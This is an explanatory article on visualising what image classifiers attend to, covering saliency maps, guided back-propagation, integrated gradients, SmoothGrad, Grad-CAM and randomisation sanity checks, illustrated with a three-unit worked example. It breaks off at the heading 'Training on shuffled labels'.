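# Visualising which units and pathways activate in a neural network: saliency maps, network dissection and records of training

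## Activations, gradients and the four questions a picture can answer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small arithmetic steps arranged in layers. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the class "dog". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside those steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Because nobody chooses these numbers by hand, even the people who built a network often can't tell what a given part of it does. Researchers have developed ways of drawing the network's internal numbers as pictures to find out.

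Two of the best-known methods for image networks are the saliency map and network dissection. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps for a deep image classifier, scoring each pixel of a photograph by its influence on a chosen output. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored each internal unit by how well its strongest responses overlap with regions that people have labelled "lamp", "cat" or "leg". Both methods can produce a photograph with a bright patch on it, but the patch marks the pixels that most influence the output in a saliency map and the region where a unit responds most strongly in network dissection.

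### Units, layers and activation maps

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant (the bias), and passes the total, z, through a fixed rule to produce a number called its activation. In the image networks discussed here, that rule is mostly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a bend like the one at zero, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describes this nonlinearity as crucial to a network's ability to approximate any smooth function. Training changes the weights and biases but not the rule.

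A layer is a group of units that take their inputs from the layer before. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes a number from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional layer uses fewer weights because it slides one small grid of them, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position to compute a weighted sum. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which a 2×2 filter fits in four positions on a 3×3 image and so produces a 2×2 grid of outputs.

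Suppose the left and middle columns of that 3×3 image are dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), and the filter has −1 in its left column and +1 in its right. Both rows of the output are then 0, 2. The 2s mark where dark turns to bright. If we swap dark and bright in the image, the rows become 0, −2, which ReLU turns into 0, 0, so this filter responds to an edge in one direction only. *CNN 101* (2020), an interactive teaching tool, shows this in its heatmaps, where the red pixels, which stand for negative values, disappear at every ReLU step.

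The output grid is an activation map. In a convolutional network, "unit" usually means one filter together with its map, which many programmers call a channel. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the sizes for AlexNet, the 2012 network design that much of the early work examined. Its first convolutional layer has 96 units with maps of 55×55 values, and its fifth has 256 units with maps of 13×13. Pooling steps between them shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The fully connected layers near the output have 4,096 units, each with a single number and no position. One photograph produces 43,264 numbers in the fifth convolutional layer alone, so any picture of what the network is doing shows only the numbers someone chose to include.

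### The forward pass, the class score and the gradient

Computing all the activations in order, from the input up to the output, is a forward pass. In a classifier it ends with one number for each class, the class score S_c. A last step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Simonyan and colleagues used the class score before softmax, because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88. Lowering the second score to −2 raises that probability to about 0.98, although the first class's score has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues also tried using probabilities to generate images typical of a class, but the results were visually weak.

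The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Back-propagation computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass. Estimating them by nudging each input value and rerunning the network would take a forward pass for each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image. Back-propagation starts at the score, computes how sensitive the score is to each unit in the last layer, and uses the chain rule of calculus to carry those sensitivities back through each layer to the pixels. At a ReLU unit, the gradient passes through unchanged if z was positive on the forward pass and becomes zero if z was negative.

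Training also uses back-propagation. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, back-propagation computes the gradient of that loss with respect to every weight, and each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports training a network for 70 passes over 1.3 million images, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. Each step overwrites the previous weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a developer who keeps only the final copy has no earlier weights from which to reconstruct how a unit came to behave as it does.

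### A network small enough to work by hand

All of this fits into a network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h3 = max(0, x2 − x1)
S = h1 − h2 − h3

For inputs that are zero or positive, h1 is the sum of the inputs, while h2 and h3 together give the size of their difference. S subtracts the difference from the sum, which leaves twice the smaller input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a similar ReLU network, which outputs the smaller of two numbers, to show that several gradient-based methods give all the credit to one input when both matter.

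The forward pass for x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 goes like this:

| Unit | Total z before ReLU | Activation | Weight in S | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| h2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| h3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to S = 2. Unit h2 lowers the output, so setting it to zero while the rest stays the same raises S from 2 to 3. A picture that coloured the units by activation would show h1 bright, h2 dimmer and h3 dark, and a viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that h1 and h2 together produce the output.

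A contribution, unlike an activation, is always measured relative to a baseline, a reference state that counts as "nothing there". The baseline in the table is the input (0, 0), where S and every unit are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions to add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, as they do here. The unit h3 has a zero in the table but still matters for other inputs. At (1, 2), its activation is 1 and it lowers S, while h2's activation is 0.

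The gradient gives another reading of the same forward pass. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 increases h1 by 0.1 and decreases h2 by 0.1, so S rises by 0.2 and the gradient for x2 is 2. Raising x1 by the same amount increases both h1 and h2 by 0.1. These changes cancel, so S stays the same and the gradient for x1 is 0. Yet setting either x1 or x2 to zero would reduce S to 0. Whether x1 "affects" the output therefore depends on whether the word refers to a small change or to removal.

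In full-sized networks too, a unit can be highly active without mattering much for the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity in the fifth-layer map that had responded most strongly to the intact photograph. In a photograph with several objects, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the class probability fell when the square covered the dog. In another, the strongest map responded to lettering on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier using many maps at once. Their three photographs are enough to show that the strongest map can be a poor guide to the decision, but not how often this happens.

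### Four questions

At (2, 1), the small network's activations, contributions and gradients form three different lists, and each would make a different picture. It helps to decide which question the picture should answer before choosing what to draw.

| Question | Method | What it needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pixels affect this output? | Saliency map | One image and a chosen output | A score for each pixel |
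| What does a unit respond to across many images? | Network dissection | A large image set with labelled regions; forward passes only | A concept and an overlap score for each unit |
| By which routes does the signal travel? | Tracing paths, the chains of connected units from input to output | One image or a set of them, a baseline, and access to activations and weights | A sub-network with a contribution on each link |
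| How does each answer change during training? | Repeating any of the above | Saved checkpoints and a fixed set of inputs | A series of readings over time |

Questions about pixels and questions about routes have more in common than the table suggests. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort methods by what they give credit to: input features, internal components or training examples. They find the same few techniques in all three groups: perturbing something, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model. A technique that misleads about pixels may therefore also mislead about units. A series of checkpoints can show when a unit changed, but finding out which training images changed it requires methods from the third group.

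Network dissection differs from the other methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a single prediction among the input features, and it treats network dissection as a complementary programme outside that family. That seems right, since the overlap score is calculated without using the network's output. A unit could match "dog" almost perfectly and still have a weight of zero in every class score.

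Even for the pixels, there is no single correct answer. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. The two readings of x1 above are a small example of such disagreement.

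### Where the two lines of work came from

Both lines trace back in part to a 2009 technical report from the Université de Montréal, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted to know what units beyond the first layer represent. They first considered collecting the images that activate a unit most, but this left them to decide how many images to keep, what the images have in common, and which part of each one the unit was responding to.

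So Erhan and colleagues searched for an ideal input instead. Starting from random pixels, they computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image, moved the image a step in that direction, rescaled it and repeated. On handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. On 20×20 patches, the starts no longer led to a single pattern, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked at first because the data were so simple.

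Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of a convolutional network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and changed it along the gradient to raise a class's score, which produced a synthetic picture of each class. They also took the gradient at a real photograph and displayed the size of the gradient at each pixel as a saliency map. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with using a similar technique in 2010 for another kind of classifier.

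Zhou and colleagues, most of them at MIT, returned to the approach that the Montréal group had found inadequate, this time using about 200,000 images. Their network had learned from 2.4 million photographs to name 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, but its training data did not mark where any object was. To find which part of an image drove a unit, they covered one small patch at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They also showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, cropped to the active region, and asked them to name what the images had in common.

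Many of the names referred to objects. Among the 256 units of the last pooling layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. The number of units for an object correlated moderately (0.54) with how common the object was in a labelled set of scenes, and much more strongly (0.84) with how often it was the most useful object for telling one scene from another. This supports the view that the units reflect the task. But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts of things. Naming the units also required a new round of human judgement for every new network. Bau and colleagues removed that step by collecting images whose regions already had labels, so that a program could match units to labels.

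## Computing a saliency map for one image

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on one class score. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, S_c(I) = w·I + b, the weights would give the ranking directly, and it would be the same for every photograph. A deep network has no such fixed list of weights, because different ReLU units switch on for different images. Close to a given image I₀, though, a weighted sum is a good approximation. This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the score:

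S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I taken at I₀

The w in this formula is the gradient, so a single backward pass computes it. A small change to a pixel with a large w changes the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

In the small network at (2, 1), the gradient is (0, 2), so the approximation is S ≈ 2·x2. It is exact while x1 is larger than x2. At (0, 1), it gives 2, but the network's output is 0 because h2 has switched off and h3 has switched on. A saliency map doesn't show how far from the image the approximation holds.

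### From gradient to picture

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Back-propagate from that class's score, before softmax, to the pixels. A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so each pixel gets three gradients.
3. Drop the signs.
4. Keep the largest of the three: M_ij = max_c |w_ijc|, where c runs over the colours. A pixel with gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05.
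5. Repeat this for 10 cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph and average the ten maps.

The last step copies the way the network classified photographs, which was also by averaging over 10 versions.

Simonyan and colleagues gave their reason for using the score before softmax when they generated images of whole classes, but it applies to saliency maps too. The gradient of the probability is

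∂P_c/∂x = P_c × (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)

The second term includes the gradients of all the other classes, so a pixel can appear bright in a map for "dog" because it affects the score for "cat". The map also fades when the network assigns the class a probability P_c close to 1, because the two terms in the brackets almost cancel.

Taking the absolute value of each gradient makes sense when its sign depends on the background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a dark ball on a bright background, which produces negative gradients, and a white ball on a dark background, which produces positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this work. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so positive gradients are evidence for the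 class and it is better to keep the sign.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, the map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile.

### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the localisation part of ILSVRC-2013, an annual image-recognition contest in which entrants had to name an object and draw a box around it. Because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they used it to start GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by colour, rather than drawing the box directly from the map. They took the foreground colours from pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency and the background colours from pixels below the 30% quantile. They then drew the box around the largest connected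 piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the network's top five class predictions.

The network, trained only on class labels, had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner, which had trained on the localisation task, had 29.9%. The network did slightly better than its developers' entry from the year before, which had learned from bounding boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

It is harder to tell how much the map contributed to this result. Some of the errors were probably misclassifications, since the network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation images. Some of the successes are due to GraphCut, which can extend a few well-placed pixels to cover a whole animal of one colour. A box around the object is also an imperfect standard for judging an explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a photograph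 of a cabbage butterfly in which the paper's own method also highlighted part of the leaf. If the network does use the leaf, a map that stays inside the box is wrong.

### Changing the rule at a ReLU

Raw gradient maps look noisy, and changing the backward pass is one way to clean them up. Zeiler and Fergus had already built a network with a modified backward pass, the deconvnet, to find the pattern in a photograph that activated a given unit. They run the photograph forward and record the position of the maximum in each pooling region. Then they set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and pass the remaining one back down. At each layer they put the values back at the recorded positions, apply ReLU, and apply the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. They include the ReLU because activations are never negative in the forward pass, and they wanted the reconstruction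 to be positive too.

Simonyan and colleagues worked through these steps and found that all of them match ordinary back-propagation except the ReLU. Suppose R is the signal coming back to a unit and z is the unit's total on the forward pass. The signal continues downwards if:

- z > 0, for the gradient;
- R > 0, for the deconvnet;
- z > 0 and R > 0, for guided back-propagation.

The third rule comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. Their network had no pooling layers, so it had no recorded positions to guide the deconvnet, and for the higher layers the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They combined the two conditions. A negative R belongs to a unit that lowers the activation they want to picture, and they dropped those signals to leave only what had raised it. The resulting pictures were much sharper. (Sundararajan and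 colleagues write that the deconvnet, too, sends signals only through ReLUs that were on. That fits guided back-propagation, but the deconvnet ignores z.)

In the small network, this sharpness hides a difference between the inputs' effects on the output. At (2, 1), the signals arriving at h1, h2 and h3 are +1, −1 and −1. The gradient keeps the first two because those units are on, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2. The deconvnet and guided back-propagation keep only the +1 at h1. Because h1 weights the two inputs equally, both methods give (1, 1).

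They also give (1, 1) at (1, 2) and at (100, 1), since h1 is on each time and the other two signals are always negative. A network with h1 alone, which adds its inputs, would get (1, 1) as well, so networks that compute the sum and twice the smaller input get the same map. Two networks that compute the same function can also get different maps. For inputs that are zero or positive, S = 2·x2 − 2·max(0, x2 − x1) equals the small network's output, yet guided back-propagation at (2, 1) now gives (0, 2) rather than (1, 1). The gradient is (0, 2) in both versions.

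*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the inability to show negative influence a clear drawback of both methods. In the small network, only negative influence distinguishes a minimum from a sum.

### Covering part of the image

Occlusion, the grey-square test that Zeiler and Fergus ran, does without the backward pass. The effect of covering a position is the drop in the probability of the correct class:

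effect at position p = P_c(image) − P_c(image with the square at p)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Because these are probabilities after softmax, the fall could be partly due to a rise in the score for the ball. Recording S_c as well would show how much the score for "pomeranian" itself changed.

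In the small network at (2, 1), setting either input to zero reduces the output from 2 to 0, because each input contributes nothing without the other. The two effects are 2 each and add up to 4, twice the actual output, so occlusion effects can't be read as percentages of the output.

Occlusion gives 2 for x1 and the gradient gives 0, and both are correct because they measure different things. If x2 stays at 1 while x1 rises from 0, S climbs from 0 to 2 by the time x1 reaches 1, then stays at 2 however far x1 rises. The gradient is the slope at x1 = 2, where the curve is flat. Occlusion measures the total change in S between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. The gradient is therefore the right measure for checking whether a slight change in lighting could alter the score, and occlusion for checking whether the score depended on a particular spot being there.

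A flat stretch like this is called saturation. Because of it, a dark area in a gradient map can mean either that the pixels there never mattered or that the network already had more than enough of the evidence they provide.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that occlusion may lower the score simply because the training data contained nothing like a photograph with a grey square in it. The user also has to choose the square's size and colour, and a small square may have no effect if the object appears clearly in several places.

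### Averaging over many gradients

Integrated gradients is an attempt to deal with saturation while still using gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues start with a network that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then it is flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. So they take the gradient at every point on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, average the results, and multiply by the distance travelled:

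IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input's contribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

The contributions always add up in the way that Shrikumar and colleagues require:

Σ_i IG_i = S(x) − S(x′)

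Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It also lets the user check the numerical approximation. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, usually 20 to 300. If the sum of the contributions differs from the expected total by more than about 5%, the approximation needs more points.

Completeness does not determine which baseline to use. In the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) stays in the region where x1 is larger than x2, so the gradient is (0, 2) throughout. Multiplying by the distances gives (2 × 0, 1 × 2) = (0, 2). If we start from (0, 1) instead, only x1 changes along the line. Its gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 0. Both sets of attributions add up to 2, as completeness requires. The second baseline is the input with x1 set to zero, as in occlusion, so the two methods agree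 about x1.

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal, and they note that an image of pure noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, a black pixel's contribution is always zero, even if the network relies on it, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues note that any map that multiplies gradients by pixel values has the same problem and can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

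Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms and proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. This doesn't show that integrated gradients is the one correct method because, as Sarpong and Commey observe, each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method "somewhat subjective". The Shapley–Shubik method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the gains. With a zero baseline, it gives (1, 1) for the small network at (2, 1), and it also satisfies completeness.

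The signs in integrated gradients can be informative. In a network that grades eye damage from diabetes, the edges of lesions got positive contributions and the insides got negative ones. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network relies on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have shown the lesions as solid bright patches.

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but around the image rather than along a line. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle in saliency maps comes from gradients that jump about over tiny distances. They moved from one image to another that looked identical to a human, and the gradient at a single pixel changed a great deal on the way. So they add random noise to the photograph n times and average the n gradient maps:

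SmoothGrad = (1/n) × Σ M_c(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

In the small network with a σ of 0.2, the noise almost never makes x2 larger than x1, so SmoothGrad gives (0, 2) like the plain gradient. With a σ of 1, the noise makes x2 larger in about a quarter of the samples, and the result is roughly (0.5, 1.5), because a larger σ averages the gradient over a wider neighbourhood of the image.

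The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random photographs and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They acknowledged that they had no correct answer to compare the maps with, and that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide accurate information. A later paper, *AdaptGrad* (2024), finds that SmoothGrad also adds some noise, because the random changes push some pixel values outside the valid range. It puts the share of this extra noise at up to 12.6%.

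### A coarser map from a later layer

A saliency map is little help if it looks the same for "cat" as for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided back-propagation had this problem on a photograph of both animals. They then took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object, made a map for one kind, and asked 43 crowd workers which it was. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided back-propagation, no better than guessing, and 53% of the time with the deconvnet, even though its maps are less attractive.

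Grad-CAM, their own method, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because its units respond to whole objects and parts while their activation maps still have positions, which the fully connected layers lose. If A^k is the activation map of unit k and Z is the number of positions in it, the method first averages the gradient over the map to get one weight for each unit:

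α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the activation maps using those weights and removes anything negative:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose one unit has a weight of 0.5 and another has a weight of −0.5. If their activations at a position are 4 and 2, the weighted sum is 1 and the position is bright on the map. If their activations are 0 and 6, the sum is −3, which is set to zero, so the position is dark. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well without this step.

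The resulting map is coarse. With a 14×14 activation map and a 224×224 photograph, each cell covers a block of 16×16 pixels, so the map can show that the cat mattered but not whether its stripes or its ears did. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided back-propagation. Workers shown the combined images named the right object 61% of the time. Because the fine detail comes from guided back-propagation, Guided Grad-CAM shares that method's weaknesses.

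When both methods were run on VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4%, against 51.5% for the plain gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared several methods with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided back-propagation, which they take as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, so Grad-CAM is a poor substitute for occlusion when one wants to know the effect of removing part of an image.

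Grad-CAM's coarse maps can help explain why a network makes mistakes. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. The map had only suggested that the imbalance caused the errors, and the improvement after retraining supported that explanation.

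### Choosing a method

An image has thousands of pixels and a prediction is one number, so there are infinitely many ways to divide that number among the pixels, as Wang and colleagues note. The results for the small network at (2, 1) show how far apart reasonable methods can be:

| Method | Result for (x1, x2) | What the numbers measure | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | Effect of a small change | One backward pass |
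| Deconvnet | (1, 1) | Positive signals only | One backward pass |
| Guided back-propagation | (1, 1) | Positive signals through units that are on | One backward pass |
| Setting one input to zero | (2, 2) | Effect of removal | One forward pass per region |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0, 2) | Share of the change from the baseline | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | (2, 0) | The same, from another baseline | 20 to 300 backward passes |
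| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | (0, 2) | Average effect of small changes nearby | About 50 backward passes |

Grad-CAM is missing because the small network has no spatial positions to map. The method would return a single number, 3 − 1 − 0 = 2.

For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM is a sensible first look at which region matters for a class. Covering that region, preferably with more than one fill colour, tests whether the network needed it. Integrated gradients suits cases where the contributions have to add up, as long as the baseline appears next to the map. The plain gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, and SmoothGrad can help if the map is too speckled to read. Guided back-propagation is the hardest to recommend, because its sharpness makes it look more informative than it is. For any method, making a map for a second class is an easy check, and a randomisation test shows whether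 the map depends on what the network learned at all.

Grad-CAM needs more care with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, and a special class token collects the information the classifier needs. Grad-CAM relies on a token's position to show where its information came from, but after a few layers, the token that started as the top-left patch contains information from all over the image.

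Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, consider attention weights, when used as a saliency map, only a partial and insufficient clue to the network's decision. Attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers to estimate how information spreads from the image patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that rollout still has no theoretical justification. Newer variants use gradients to make the map specific to a class. Jeanneret and colleagues instead redesign the network so that the patches never mix with each other. The class score is then a sum of one contribution per patch, but the network is somewhat less accurate.

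Tests on ordinary vision transformers don't produce a clear winner. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked parts of the image first and tracks the class probability, so lower scores are better. On a small vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.49, about the same as a random ranking at 0.48, while attention rollout scored 0.22. But on 200 images of defective products, rollout scored a poor 0.77, and RISE, a relative of occlusion that covers the image with many masks, did better. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 earlier methods on 10 networks and found that each failed on at least one family of networks. The paper promotes its own method, so its ranking needs independent confirmation, but the deletion results are consistent with its findings. A method that worked on one network therefore needs to be tested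 again before it is used on another.

A language model takes tokens of text as input and outputs a score for every token that could come next. It represents each input token as a list of numbers, so a heatmap over the text usually adds up the contributions within each list. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline here, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a list of zeros, which corresponds to no real word.

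The choice of output also changes. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied mistakes by models of up to 4 billion parameters on tests of mathematics, coding and other tasks. Instead of explaining the score of the wrong token alone, they explained the difference between its score and that of a better one:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token)

Δℓ compares two tokens, whereas Simonyan and colleagues kept other classes out of the calculation. Most of the network's computation on a sentence raises both tokens' scores alike, and taking the difference removes that shared contribution. AttnLRP then divides Δℓ among the input tokens by passing it back through the network in shares, layer by layer.

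Finding a fair pair of tokens was the hard part. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the better token led the model to a correct answer, and that the model had preferred the wrong token by a clear margin. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test, yielded such a pair, and the maps were informative for only some of these mistakes.

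## Testing whether a saliency map depends on what the model learned

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the network. If the map for a photograph of a bird shows the bird's outline, most viewers will accept it as an explanation. But an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a similar outline without a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with an edge detector's output and found some of them strikingly similar. It proposed damaging the network on purpose and checking whether the map changes.

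### Randomising the weights

The main version of the test, cascading randomisation, has four steps:

1. Make a map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, leaving the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

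A fully random network has learned nothing, so if a method's maps barely change when the trained weights are randomised, they can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained, and got similar results.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using signed scores and one using absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. When they compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs, the average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly higher value means the maps have something in common.

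Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 blocks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided back-propagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network was random. On an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, guided back-propagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a random one.

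For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the measure kept the signs. The signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but without the signs the maps still resembled the original, and the bird remained visible after several blocks. This happens because the method multiplies the gradients by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is the pixel's value when the baseline is black. Suppose two pixels have values of 100 and 1. Random gradients of 0.5 and −0.8 give contributions of 50 and −0.8, while −0.3 and 0.6 give −30 and 0.6. If we ignore the signs, the first pixel's contribution is far larger both times, but if we keep them, it is the larger one in the first case and the smaller one in the second.

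In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication and found that the SSIM fell by almost half. They also tested integrated gradients on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify the sentiment of sentences. BERT's maps changed after randomisation even with the multiplication, probably because each word's score is a sum of many numbers with no visible pattern, and the positive and negative parts tend to cancel. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier.

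### Why guided back-propagation redraws the photograph

The small network shows how guided back-propagation can give the same result after the weights change. If we change the output weights from (1, −1, −1) to (1, −3, −5), the output at (2, 1) falls from 2 to 0 and the gradient changes from (0, 2) to (−2, 4). Guided back-propagation still gives (1, 1), because it keeps only the +1 signal at h1.

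This example keeps all the signs the same, while real randomisation flips about half of them. With output weights of (−1, 1, 1), guided back-propagation would give (1, −1), so three units are too few to reproduce the full failure. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what happens with many units in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

Take a small patch y of the photograph and a large number of filters with random weights w. Guided back-propagation keeps a filter only if the filter responded to the patch (w·y > 0) and the signal coming back to it is positive. Every filter that responded points partly in the direction of the patch. The rest of each filter is random and averages out, which leaves

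average of the kept filters ∝ y / ‖y‖

The random weights in the higher layers only determine which of these filters are excluded, and the rest still average to the patch. Reassembling the patches gives approximately the original photograph, whichever class score the calculation started from. The plain gradient also keeps the negative signals, so about half of the filters get a minus sign and the total is noise.

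The deconvnet ignores whether a filter responded, and it also produces noise in the simplest random network. Adding max-pooling makes it redraw the photograph too, because max-pooling tends to select the positions that did respond. Small patches also help, because the averaging then needs fewer filters to work. In a fully connected random network, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

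In a trained network, guided back-propagation recovers only part of the image. Many first-layer filters learn to detect edges and don't respond to flat patches, so plain backgrounds disappear and the map appears to locate the object. But this filtering is nearly the same for every class. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the fully connected ones, guided back-propagation gave almost the same map as before. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map hardly changed.

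### Training on shuffled labels

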